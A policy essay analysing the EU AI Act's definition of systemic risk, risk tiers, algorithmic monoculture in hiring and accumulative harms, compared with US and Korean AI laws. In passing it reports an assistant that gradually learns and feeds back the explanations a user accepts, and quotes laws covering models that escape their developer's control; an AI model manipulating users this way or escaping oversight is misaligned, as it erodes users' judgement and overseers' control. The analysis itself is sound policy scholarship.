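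Both the AI Act and the DSA apply when a company builds a model into a very large platform. Recital 118 of the AI Act then presumes that the company meets its AI Act duties by complying with the DSA, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues think this can work only if the DSA assessment examines how the model and the platform make each other's risks worse. An invented fact is a single error in a laboratory test, but millions may read it if a search engine puts it at the top of its results. PPC Land's *systemic risk* reports that in January 2026 the Commission extended its DSA case against X to Grok and asked whether X had assessed the risks before deployment.

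### Three tests

Hacker and colleagues apply both laws, and their own criteria, to three kinds of large-scale harm.

| Harm | DSA | AI Act's systemic-risk rules | Their own criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Yes, by name | Yes, though the evidence is mixed | Systemic |
| False outputs ("hallucinations") | Yes, on very large platforms and search engines | Doubtful | Generally systemic |
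| Environmental damage | Yes, by interpretation | Yes | Systemic |

They find the AI Act sufficient in two cases out of three, which is a better result than their general criticism would suggest.

On discrimination, they cite evidence that training can reduce open prejudice in large models, while hidden bias seems to grow with model size in the Llama and GPT families. That evidence alone would hardly show that the risk is specific to the leading models, but they add that people use these models for more purposes and trust them more, so the same bias does more damage. Discrimination easily meets the market condition, because biased hiring software matches workers to the wrong jobs and biased credit scoring keeps capital from people who could put it to use.

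False outputs are harder to fit into the definition. Hacker and colleagues cite a study that measured error rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. These models are old, but the trend still matters. Better models make fewer factual errors, so the risk looks less specific to frontier models with each generation. Hacker and colleagues offer one argument for still including it, which is that a leading model may state a falsehood more convincingly and back it with sources that look right, so people are more likely to act on it. They call this "a narrow road" at best. Providers of high-risk systems will have to address false outputs in their risk management, but most chatbots are not high-risk systems.

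The Code of Practice lists hallucination among the tendencies that providers should consider, yet a provider could follow the Code, find that its model misleads a great many people, and still conclude that this is not a systemic risk in law.

They count how widely people use the leading models when assessing discrimination, but rely mainly on error rates when assessing false outputs. If wide use counts for one harm, it should count for the other, and false outputs would then have a much better chance of qualifying as a systemic risk.

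Environmental damage fits the definition more easily. Larger models use more energy and water, and reasoning models, which do more computation before they answer, use even more, so the harm is greatest from frontier models. Article 34 of the DSA does not mention the environment, so the argument under that law relies on public health and fundamental rights.

The market condition did not exclude any of the three harms. All the difficulty came from the words "specific to", so deleting the reference to the Union market would make the law clearer but would probably bring few additional risks under the definition. If lawmakers removed both conditions, a systemic risk would be any foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale across the value chain.

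### Counting the people a model reaches

If capability is the wrong test, the obvious alternative is the number of users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research centre, sets out how to count them.

Röttger and colleagues are concerned with harms that arise only because many people use the same model. A chatbot that leans slightly to one political side, or reinforces gender stereotypes when it helps with a story, has little effect in one conversation but may shift what a society believes over millions of them. Any reasonably capable model can do this, even if nobody misuses it. They judge such risks less severe than help with a biological weapon, but "almost certainly materialising right now".

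The European Commission partly accepts this argument. In its questions and answers on the AI Act, it acknowledges that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it tools and memory).

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot but not someone who reads an article that the chatbot wrote. They argue that if such readers counted, every internet user would be within reach of every major model.

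Their proposal works as follows:

1. Every company that gives people access to general-purpose models, including one that hosts another developer's model, checks whether its total number of users exceeds a reporting threshold, probably in the thousands.
2. Companies above the threshold report each month how many people sent a given model more than a minimum number of requests. They count registered accounts, or internet addresses where users do not register.
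3. The regulator adds up the reports for each model.
4. If the total passes a second threshold, probably in the millions, the regulator treats reach as a factor in deciding whether the model poses systemic risk.

Suppose 40 million people use the companion app, 3 million use the same model through another chatbot service, and 2 million use it through a bank's help page. The service and the bank connect to the model through its programming interface, where each looks like a single user. Because they also report their own customers, the regulator counts roughly 45 million users.

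Röttger and colleagues reject download counts and press coverage, which are easier to collect but show popularity rather than use. They also reject surveys, because respondents often do not know which version of a model they are using. They would start the reporting several months before setting the thresholds, since nobody outside the companies has good figures. They leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

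Counting users suits aggregate harm well but is much weaker for cumulative harm, because a person who sends a companion app ten messages a month counts the same as one who talks to it for four hours every night. Counting each version of a model separately could also hide some of its reach, unless the regulator added the counts together. For example, a provider that spread 40 million users over five versions might report 8 million for each.

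The duties would also need some adjustment. Röttger and colleagues think most of them would suit risks from reach, since a provider could report tests for political bias alongside tests for knowledge of weapons. But protecting a model from theft does not reduce its stereotypes. They also list drawbacks: more companies would have duties, catastrophic risks would get less attention, there would be political disputes over what counts as bias, and the regulator would need a second kind of expertise.

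### A protein model outside the rules

Adding a user count or widening Article 3(65) would still leave out some dangerous models, because the chapter applies only to general-purpose models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a protein design model, made by the company EvolutionaryScale, that apparently is not general-purpose. A researcher gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, shape or function, and the model fills in the rest. It comes in three sizes, with 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters, and anyone can download a version of the smallest.

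Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing the biological agent and turning it into a weapon. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and that other researchers doubt whether such tools add much to the danger. But biological weapons are one of the four risks on the Code's fixed list, so lawmakers and drafters plainly had this kind of harm in mind.

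The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 are the obstacle. Under their indicative test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins, so it does not meet this test. The guidelines justify the test on the grounds that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and they give models of physical systems as an example of what falls outside. The Act itself is less clear, because it requires "significant generality" and a wide range of distinct tasks without specifying whether many tasks within biology would be enough. Annex XIII, which guides the Commission when it designates models, even mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output.

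According to Qureshi and colleagues, the smallest ESM3 does pass the computation half of the test, with 1.07 × 10^24 operations. That figure looks far too high for it. The usual estimate for one pass through the 771 billion training tokens that they report is:

6 × 1.4 billion parameters × 771 billion tokens ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 operations

This is well under 10^23. The higher figure fits the 98-billion-parameter version much better. If so, the downloadable version meets neither part of the test, and dropping the language requirement would not be enough to include it.

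Qureshi and colleagues propose several remedies. The Commission could designate ESM3 under the Act as it stands, by reading "generality" more broadly, and could revise its guidelines, which are not binding. Lawmakers could amend Article 51 so that a model can enter the systemic-risk class without being general-purpose. The EU could also use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with military uses, which do not currently list biological models. Qureshi and colleagues favour designation together with new guidelines. That would be quick, but a court might not accept that a model which only handles proteins is general-purpose. An amendment would take longer but would be less open to that challenge.

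### Burden, the open track and discretion

Hacker and colleagues concede that a legislature may reasonably limit the heavier duties to certain models to spare small companies, provide a clear rule or concentrate enforcement where it is most useful. It could set those limits by computation, benchmark results, release date or company size. They ask only that the Act state such limits openly and keep them separate from the definition of systemic risk.

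EU judges give lawmakers wide discretion in setting thresholds. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *DSA* (2025), a press release on the Amazon judgment, describes the distinction based on user numbers as "neither arbitrary nor manifestly inappropriate". Judges would probably treat a limit based on capabilities similarly.

But Article 3(65) helps determine which providers have the heavier duties, and it also determines which risks those providers must look for. Concern about burden is a good reason to keep the number of providers small, but a weaker reason to shorten the list of risks for a laboratory that already employs a safety team and tests its models. Lawmakers could delete "specific to", keep the present threshold and regulate the same companies, which would then have to treat false outputs as a possible systemic risk. That change alone would not cover the companion app, because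 its provider would still have to qualify for the heavier duties through its reach.

Another reply is that the definition is already open enough. Palumbo argues that the words "society as a whole" make the AI Act's list of protected interests practically unlimited, much like the DSA's. He adds that the AI Act can cover a powerful model with few users, which the DSA cannot. Under the Code, providers must also look for risks beyond the four on the fixed list.

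Hacker and colleagues answer that nobody knows whether providers or the AI Office will take the Code's open search for new kinds of harm seriously. Carey expects companies to concentrate on risks they can measure, and points out that the drafters had moved fundamental rights to a secondary list. Röttger and colleagues found that the drafters deliberately focused on frontier capabilities in that draft. The final Code also repeats the condition that a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, so a new kind of harm found in the search counts only if it meets that condition. Palumbo's comparison of protected interests does not resolve this legal difficulty.

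The most serious objection to a wider definition is that it would give companies and the Commission too much discretion. Palumbo observes that providers already have to decide political questions about what damages public security or civic discourse, and that no agreed theory explains how digital technology harms such systems. Carey objects that the Act largely leaves the companies that create systemic risk to decide what it includes. A broader definition would leave them even more to decide.

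The four criteria would reduce this discretion only a little. They exclude isolated errors, even grave ones such as ChatGPT's false statement connecting a Norwegian man with child murder. But all three large-scale harms that Hacker and colleagues tested count as systemic under the criteria, which set no thresholds for scale or irreversibility. In the case of the ten lenders, a regulator applying the criteria would ask how many of them depend on the same model, which is a better question than how advanced the model is, but would still have to decide how many is too many.

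## The case that risk tiers judge single uses and miss accumulated effects

A better definition of systemic risk would improve the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models but would not change the rest of the Act, which regulates one system at a time according to its intended purpose. Every provider of a CV-ranking tool could show that its own product is accurate and unbiased without anyone examining the tools' combined effects. Smuha criticised the Commission's 2021 proposal on these grounds, arguing that it assessed high-risk systems in isolation and ignored the long-term effects of widespread use.

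### One model, five employers

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same five employers, and each employer rejects half of them. If the employers screen independently, the chance that all five reject a given applicant is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5^5 ≈ 3%

About 31 people get no interview anywhere. If all five employers instead use the same screening model, and it always gives the same verdict on an applicant, they all reject the same 500 people. Those 500, or 50% of applicants, then get no interview anywhere.

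Each employer still rejects 500 applicants and interviews 500. The five employers still hold 2,500 interviews in total, but these now go to 500 people instead of 969. An assessment of any one employer's system would find a 50% rejection rate in both cases. If the model rejects men and women at the same rate, it also passes a test for sex bias.

The result depends on how many different models the employers use:

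| Different models among the five employers | Applicants whom all five reject |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 4 | 6.3% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |

Researchers call this situation an algorithmic monoculture. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) uses a similar stylised case, in which every company has the same criteria and system, so each applicant gets interviews everywhere or nowhere. It also proposes the "component-sharing hypothesis" that outcomes become more alike even when systems share only some of their parts. If that is right, tools from five vendors could produce some of the same effect when they all run on one general-purpose model.

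### How realistic the example is

The example assumes that everyone applies to all five employers, that the employers want the same qualities, and that the model gives an applicant the same result every time. Its least realistic assumption is that employers without a shared model would decide independently. Five recruiters who read the same CV will often agree, because some applicants are stronger than others.

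Suppose half the applicants are strong and half are weak. Each employer rejects 20% of the strong ones and 80% of the weak ones, which still makes 50% overall. With five separate models, the share of applicants whom all five reject is:

0.5 × 0.2^5 + 0.5 × 0.8^5 ≈ 16%

On these numbers, switching to a shared model that rejects the same half of people every time would triple the share who are shut out. That is a large effect, but far smaller than the sixteenfold increase in the simple example.

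Real applicants may also seldom meet the same model twice. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) used data from pymetrics, a company that supplies screening models to employers. The study compared how often applicants were rejected by every firm they applied to with the rate expected if the firms' decisions were unrelated. It estimated that rate by substituting a randomly chosen applicant at each of the same firms. Some employers used an identical model, but the impact was limited because very few people had applied to more than one of them. The study may have undercounted shared models because it identified them by ID, and one model can have several IDs. Data from a single vendor also cannot show how often applicants meet the same underlying model through different vendors.

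*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a shared hiring model mostly changes who is left out, not how many. If 1,000 people compete for 250 jobs, 750 of them will go without, however the employers choose. Rejection by one firm also need not mean rejection by all, because once the first firm has hired the top candidate, the next firm chooses from a different pool, even if it ranks people in the same way. A shared model could also make some searches fail, because all the firms pursue the same few candidates.

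This is a good answer to the claim that shared models must increase unemployment, but it is less helpful to the people at the bottom of the shared ranking. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes monoculture as a severe bottleneck in access to opportunity. It also reports Creel and Hellman's argument that exclusion on this scale is unfair to the individual even if the model is accurate overall.

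Repetition makes the unfairness worse. Suppose the 1,000 people apply to all five employers again a year later, with the same CVs. If the employers screen independently, the chance that a person is rejected all ten times is 0.5^10, or about 1 in 1,000. If they share a model that hasn't changed, the chance is still 50%. A shared model can repeat the same mistake about the same person for years, while chance rejections tend to even out when employers judge separately.

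### Harms that individuals cannot easily pursue

Smuha distinguishes between individual, collective and societal harm. In her account, a biased facial recognition system does societal harm because everyone, including people it never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. In the hiring example, each rejected applicant may suffer individual harm, and the 500 together suffer collective harm. The harm is societal if one model's peculiarities determine who can find work in a whole region.

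EU law relies heavily on individuals to challenge harmful practices. Smuha gives three reasons why they may not do so. The first is the "knowledge gap problem", in which people do not know that a system has harmed them, or cannot prove it. An applicant who receives five rejections, for example, has no reason to suspect a common cause. The second is the "threshold problem", in which each person's loss is too small to justify the cost of a legal challenge. The third is the "egocentrism problem", in which someone consents to a practice for their own benefit and other people bear the consequences. For example, a user may give an app personal data that a political campaign then uses to target somebody else.

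Lawmakers have since addressed some of Smuha's complaints about the 2021 proposal. The proposal prohibited manipulative AI only where it caused physical or psychological harm, did not treat emotion recognition as high-risk, and gave the public no right to complain to a regulator. According to Smuha and Yeung, the final Act bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, lists it as high-risk elsewhere, and lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement lodge a complaint. Recital 29 makes clear that the ban on manipulation can now cover harm that accumulates. But providers of high-risk systems still have to look for risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights", a list that does not include harm to the labour market as a whole.

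### What risk regulation tends to leave out

Smuha worries that the law concentrates on individuals, whereas Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, points out that risk analysis usually deals with populations, and that averages can hide what happens to individuals. Regulators have often set acceptable levels of risk for an average adult white man, which disadvantages everyone who differs from him. Similarly, a screening model with excellent average accuracy could be wrong every time about people with unusual careers.

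The two criticisms are compatible. Risk regulation can be based on total harm across a population, but the AI Act leaves providers to assess most of that total, and each provider knows mainly about its own product.

Kaminski describes several weaknesses that lawmakers import when they choose risk regulation, which she calls its "policy baggage". One is that it focuses on fixing a technology so that people can use it, and seldom on whether they should use it at all. A provider of hiring software, for example, would work on the model's error rate but have little reason to ask whether most employers in a region should rely on the same model.

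Risk regulation also works best on harms that can be measured. It tends to give harms such as car crashes and wrong doses of medicine priority over losses of dignity or autonomy, which are harder to measure. Quantifying risk can also obscure political choices. American regulators used a factor of one hundred to convert the results of animal studies into safe limits for carcinogens in human food, and choosing that factor was a policy decision. Deciding how much "residual risk" is acceptable in a hiring tool is the same sort of decision.

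Kaminski also expects "cliff effects" between tiers that are "probably too sharp". A tool just outside the high-risk list is exempt from almost all of the many duties that apply to one just inside it, even if the exempt tool has many more users.

She was writing about the draft Act, and she doesn't recommend abandoning risk regulation, which she thinks may fit well enough in many ways. In Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, she notes that AI harms tend to be systemic, occur at scale and raise causation problems that make them hard to take to court. These are reasons to prefer rules that prevent harm.

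### Small effects over long periods

The hiring example needs only five employers and one afternoon of screening. Other harms take years to develop. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two ways in which AI could destroy civilisation or permanently cripple it. In the "decisive" version, a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe. The "accumulative" version runs as follows:

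1. Many different AI systems cause limited damage, for instance to public trust, computer security or employment.
2. The damage spreads between connected parts of society, such as from the labour market to politics.
3. The problems make one another worse, and institutions become less able to recover.
4. An event that a healthier society would have survived sets off a collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes have ruined public debate, criminals have taken over household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, and governments struggle to organise a joint response while they deal with crises and failing infrastructure at home. No single AI system in the story would have looked like a threat to civilisation on its own.

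The story describes a possible mechanism and gives no estimate of how likely it is. Kasirzadeh also leaves open how to set the critical thresholds. An obvious objection is that nobody could track so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring and to test the idea in simulations. This is a reasonable research programme, but a regulator could not yet use it to decide whether a particular product should go on sale.

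The criticism of risk tiers depends only on the much weaker claim that several tolerable harms can make each other worse, which seems very likely. For example, people in a town that has lost jobs to automation may be more receptive to false stories about who is to blame, and the providers of the software involved in each harm would have no reason to consult each other.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, apply similar reasoning to individual users. They coin the term "trajectory neglect" for the habit of underestimating harms that depend on a history of use. They attribute it to safety work's focus on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. Their example is a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and free of prohibited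 content, so a reviewer would approve any one of them. Over many sessions, however, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and offers more like them.

Li and colleagues give three reasons why such harm is hard to see:

- **Salience and observability.** Anyone can copy a dangerous answer and inspect it, but a gradual loss of independent judgement leaves no comparable record.
- **Attribution.** If a user becomes lonelier while talking to a chatbot, the chatbot may have caused the loneliness, or the loneliness may have led the user to the chatbot. Both can be true.
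- **Measurement.** Researchers must choose an outcome, a starting point and a period of time. An average can hide a group that suffers harm, while a search through many small groups can produce false findings.

Research on social media has found that people who receive approval for expressing moral outrage express more of it later. Li and colleagues treat such findings as a guide to what researchers should measure in chatbots, not as proof that chatbots have the same effects. Repeated chatbot use can also help people learn or feel less alone, and experiments on it so far have had mixed results.

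Li and colleagues propose testing whole histories of use. An evaluator would vary the order in which a user discloses things, the pauses between sessions and the memory settings, and would test the product in the form people receive it. Simulated users can reveal how the system behaves, but showing that it makes anyone dependent requires studies of real people. Li and colleagues accept that this is expensive, and would ask for less evidence about a tool for one isolated task than about a long-term personal adviser. The testing also puts privacy at risk, since detecting a harmful pattern may mean keeping the user's most sensitive conversations.

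Sorting products by how long people rely on them would give quite different results from the Act's tiers. A CV-screening tool is high-risk even though an applicant might encounter it only once, while a companion app that someone uses every night for three years is normally subject only to transparency duties.

### How companies adapt to the tiers

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that missing evidence is only part of the problem. AI systems, their users, the companies that sell them and the rules themselves form a complex adaptive system, in which the parts react to one another. Small causes can have large effects, and parts that are harmless separately can cause harm when they interact. Risk tiers, in Paz's view, assume that regulators can list the harms in advance and that companies will not change their behaviour in unexpected ways. But a company might move the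 harm somewhere less visible by splitting a high-risk product into modules that each fall outside the category, or by leaving the risky step to its customers.

The five employers could fall into this kind of trap. Suppose each has its own screening tool, but the high-risk duties make these tools too expensive to maintain, so all five switch to the same certified vendor. Each employer now has a better documented and perhaps less biased tool, but the share of applicants whom all five reject has risen from 3% to 50%. *Algorithmic Pluralism* names cost as one cause of monoculture, because few organisations can afford to build their own systems. Nobody can yet say whether the AI Act will have this effect, since the duties for hiring tools do not apply until December 2027.

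Paz concludes that better risk models cannot solve the problem, which he calls "ontological" rather than a matter of insufficient knowledge. The hiring example suggests that this is too strong. Total rejection is an effect of the whole market, but anyone with the five lists of rejected applicants could calculate it in a few minutes. Paz offers no data, and companies also adapt to tax law and building codes without making those laws pointless. His own proposals include simulating a policy before adopting it, which closely resembles risk assessment with wider boundaries.

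The argument is stronger where nobody can estimate the probabilities. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, thinks some AI technologies present deep uncertainties instead of calculable risks. Kasirzadeh's chain of events is probably a case of deep uncertainty, but the hiring example is not.

### What an assessor may examine

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to consider the "known and reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended, and it does not limit this to a single use. If the intended use is repeated, the foreseeable risks include those of repeated use. For example, Annex III covers software that decides what level of education a pupil should receive. Suppose such a tool places a girl slightly too low, she gets easier work, and the next year's placement relies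 on her results. A provider that had tested only one placement could hardly claim to have covered the foreseeable risks.

Providers can examine groups as well, and the Act requires them to check their data for bias. They must also monitor their systems after sale, so they will have evidence from more than one customer.

The joint effect of several customers is harder to fit into the risk assessment. Article 9(3) limits the assessment to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information. A vendor that sells one model to all five employers could reduce the risk that they all reject the same applicant by training separate versions, letting each employer set its own criteria, or telling buyers how many of their competitors use the same model. There is therefore a decent argument that the vendor must consider this risk.

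But the risk has to concern health, safety or fundamental rights. Rejection by five employers does not obviously violate any right unless the model disadvantages a protected group. An applicant might invoke the right to engage in work under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but that right probably does not protect anyone against private employers who happen to make the same decision.

If five vendors sell similar models, no single vendor can prevent their combined harm. Smuha and Yeung see two ways to read Article 9(3) in such cases. Providers could take it to mean that they may ignore any risk they cannot reduce. The Act's stated aims suggest instead that a system may not be sold if it poses an unacceptable risk that the provider cannot reduce. Neither reading works well here, because the first leaves the combined harm out of the assessment and the second could ban five products that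 are each harmless alone.

Much also depends on who does the assessing. Most providers of Annex III systems certify their own systems and decide which remaining risks are acceptable. Smuha and Yeung doubt that the people who bear those risks would always agree. National authorities can demand documents when they suspect a breach, but do not approve systems in advance. An assessor can look at groups and repeated use, and sometimes has to, but no one has a clear duty to compare separate providers' systems.

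This makes the tiers incomplete but still useful. If the shared hiring model were biased against women, an ordinary test of that one system could reveal it, and a single correction would help applicants at all five employers. The documentation and logs that providers of high-risk systems must keep would also give a regulator most of what it needs to study the market. Fry traces risk-based regulation to Britain in the 1990s, where it became popular as a way to direct limited resources to the most serious problems. The tiers can do this reasonably well as long as nobody takes "minimal risk" to mean that a product does little harm in total.

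Under the risk tiers, nobody has the job of looking across products. Smuha proposes a public body that would collect independent information on AI's effects on society, much as the European Environment Agency does for the environment. Kasirzadeh proposes several bodies, each monitoring one sector and sharing data with the others. For hiring, even a simple register of how many employers use each model would be a useful start.

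### Responsibility for a joint effect

Philosophers use the term "problem of many hands" for cases where so many people contribute to a harm that no one seems responsible for it. Smuha finds this problem at three levels. Several companies may supply the components of one system, several people within an organisation may shape how it uses the system, and many organisations may use similar systems at once.

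The example of the five employers shows why the last of these is awkward. If one employer switched to an independent model, the share of applicants whom all five reject would fall from 50% to 25%, so 250 more people would get an interview. In that sense, that employer is responsible for 250 exclusions. The same is true of each of the other four, which brings the total to 1,250, although only 500 people were excluded. A court could not divide the blame this way, and each employer could truthfully say that its own hiring was fair.

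The vendor is a better candidate. It knows all five customers, profits from each sale and could end the problem by itself. A duty on vendors to check for overlap would also avoid punishing an employer for its competitors' choices.

The rejected applicants are in a weaker position. Kaminski notes that risk regulation rarely compensates people, and an applicant would find it hard to prove that a different model would have led to a job. Article 86 gives many people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system plays a part in a decision that seriously affects them. But each employer would explain only its own decision and would not have to mention that four others had used the same model.

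If five vendors have built different products on one general-purpose model, the model's provider might be the only company able to notice the overlap. It has a duty to look for such effects only if its model is in the systemic-risk class. Even then, it could argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models, because old and simple screening software can cause the same harm.

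## The case that other laws should deal with societal harm

If the five employers had bought the same paper aptitude test instead of the same screening model, the same 500 applicants would fail it at every employer, and the AI Act would not apply. On this view, the harm comes from how the hiring market works, and a law about hiring should deal with it whatever tool the employers use.

The case for limiting risk tiers to concrete uses starts with what providers can control. The provider of a CV-ranking tool can test it, correct it and take responsibility for it, but cannot fix problems across the labour market. An authority that inspects such a tool knows what to look for, and the provider can find out in advance whether the tool complies. Labour inspectors, competition authorities and courts already handle some of the wider effects, with powers and experience that an AI regulator would need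 years to acquire. Some of the wider questions, such as how much work a country should automate, are also political and are better decided by its parliament than in a company's risk assessment.

### Regulating a technology instead of a risk

Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, favors risk-based regulation but argues that the AI Act often departs from it. In his account, a risk-based law regulates how people use a technology, not the technology itself. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, supported the research.

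Ebers argues that the Act's chapter on general-purpose models fails this test. The provider of a CV-ranking tool can name a harm, such as unfair rejection, and estimate how often it happens, but a general-purpose model has no particular use, so its provider has no particular harm to estimate. Ebers concludes that "systemic risk" describes an impact on the market or society and is not a risk in the Act's own sense of probability combined with severity. The Act instead uses a threshold for training computation to decide which models are dangerous. Ebers objects that danger also depends on context and the quality of training, that smaller models can be just as risky, and that France and Germany lobbied to keep their own start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below the threshold.

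Ebers's point about estimation seems too strong. A provider that expects one in 200 undecided voters to change their vote after using its chatbot has roughly estimated both a probability and a harm. The Code of Practice, which did not exist when Ebers wrote, also supplies some of the guidance he found missing. Ebers himself notes that risk analysis usually measures harm across a whole society, so it is odd to treat harm to society as something other than a risk.

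Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) make a related criticism in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank. (Amazon and Microsoft were among its supporters.) They distinguish three meanings of technological neutrality: that a law treats technologies with the same function alike, that it lasts as technology changes, or that it does not steer innovation towards one solution.

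Telecommunications law shows how a seemingly neutral definition can treat similar services differently. In 2002 the EU defined a communications service as one that mainly conveys signals over a network. Many internet calling services later fell outside this definition, although customers used them for the same purpose as a telephone. Telephone companies complained for years about the unequal rules, until lawmakers replaced the definition.

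Meyers and colleagues expect the computation threshold to become outdated in a similar way. Developers can now "distil" a large model by using its outputs to train a much smaller one that performs almost as well on many tasks. The small model may have most of the large one's risks. Under the Commission's guidelines, it counts as part of the original model if the same provider made both, but a small model made by another company may fall below the threshold and avoid the heavier duties.

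This is a good argument against the threshold but a weaker one against regulating systemic risk at all. Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as a more neutral measure, since risk grows with the number of people exposed. The companion app with 40 million users would then be one of the first products to qualify. They also want companies throughout the supply chain to share information about harm after release. At present, if someone dies in an incident involving a smaller general-purpose model and a system that is not high-risk, only the system's provider must report it under general product safety rules. A more neutral AI Act could therefore cover more societal harm than the present one.

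### Closed lists and missing benefits

Ebers also objects to Annex III, in which lawmakers decided in advance which uses are typically dangerous. The Act does not require anyone to assess how dangerous a particular system is before placing it in a tier, and a provider must run a risk-management process only if its system is already on the list. A tool that finds duplicate entries in a recruitment database is presumed to be high-risk, and its provider has to document why it should be exempt. The provider of a care robot that talks to elderly patients every day may have almost no duties if the robot does not qualify as a medical device.

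Ebers adds that little evidence supports the lists. The Commission admitted in 2021 that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and it relied heavily on public consultations. The Council and Parliament then added items with little or no explanation. Ebers calls the result a political compromise and "largely arbitrary".

Closed lists give companies certainty, and assessing each case would be slower and more expensive. But his criticism partly supports those who want the law to reach further. If regulators judged products by the danger they actually pose, a companion app that people use every night would need an assessment that the law does not currently require.

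Ebers's third complaint is that the AI Act takes account of risks but not benefits. Under EU law on medical devices, a manufacturer can justify a risk by showing that the benefits outweigh it. It is unclear whether the AI Act permits the same trade-off, though a hospital might reasonably prefer an opaque model that detects more tumours to a transparent one that misses some. The Commission must consider benefits when it adds uses to Annex III, but only as one factor among many. Ebers would make them a separate criterion.

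That seems right in principle, especially for effects that accumulate. If regulators add up small harms over a billion conversations, they should add up the small benefits too. But benefits are usually easier to measure. Suppose the shared screening model saves each employer €40 per application. With 1,000 applicants and five employers, that comes to €200,000, which will appear in the employers' accounts. The harm to the 469 extra people who get no interview anywhere depends on how long they stay out of work and what that does to them, which nobody records. Unless someone has a duty to measure the harm, weighing it against the benefits will tend to favour the product.

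Ebers thinks the Commission could correct most of the faults in the chapter on general-purpose models by revising thresholds and issuing guidelines, and he doesn't propose abolishing it. He also accepts that risk-based regulation usually needs other rules alongside it. The case for leaving societal harm to other laws therefore depends on what those laws do.

### Four laws outside the EU

California, New York, South Korea and Colorado have each chosen a different starting point from the EU's.

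| Law | Trigger | Harms covered | Cumulative harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million as well | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Outside the definition |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Use in a listed sector, or very large training computation | Harm to life, physical safety and basic rights | No specific rule |
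| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Automated output that materially influences a decision in one of seven areas | Adverse decisions about individuals | Each decision treated separately |

### California and New York

California and New York both regulate the companies that develop the largest models. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that the two laws use the same thresholds.

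The final New York text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Before it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments. Every three months it must normally send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

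These duties cover only deaths or damage to which a model contributes by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The harm must also arise from "a single incident", a phrase the California Assembly also used in its analysis of SB 53.

Suppose criminals use AI agents that act on their own to steal $20,000 from each of 100,000 people over a year. The total is $2 billion, twice the statutory amount. But each theft looks like a separate incident, so on the natural reading the definition does not cover them. A lawyer could argue that one coordinated campaign is one incident. That argument might work for thefts committed in a single weekend, but it would be much harder to make for thefts that increase slowly over the year. A gradual loss of trust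 in the news, or of users' ability to cope without a chatbot, meets no part of the definition.

Neither legislature set out to deal with such harm, so the omission is a limit of the laws more than a defect. Both left room for changes. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes a finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. From 2028, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will publish a yearly report with any amendments it recommends and aggregated information on incidents. That report could reveal patterns across developers, though only among incidents serious enough to meet the law's definition.

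### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

The computation threshold could miss even some of the models lawmakers meant to cover. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10^25 operations by the usual estimate, just under the threshold. Such a model could still be one of the most capable on the market if its developer used better data or training methods than rivals did.

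A model below the threshold would not be a "frontier model" under either law. Its developer would still be a large frontier developer if it had revenue above $500 million and had trained another model above the threshold. It would then need a safety framework, but the framework and the pre-release reports would have to cover only its frontier models. A rival whose equally capable models never crossed the threshold would have no duties under these laws.

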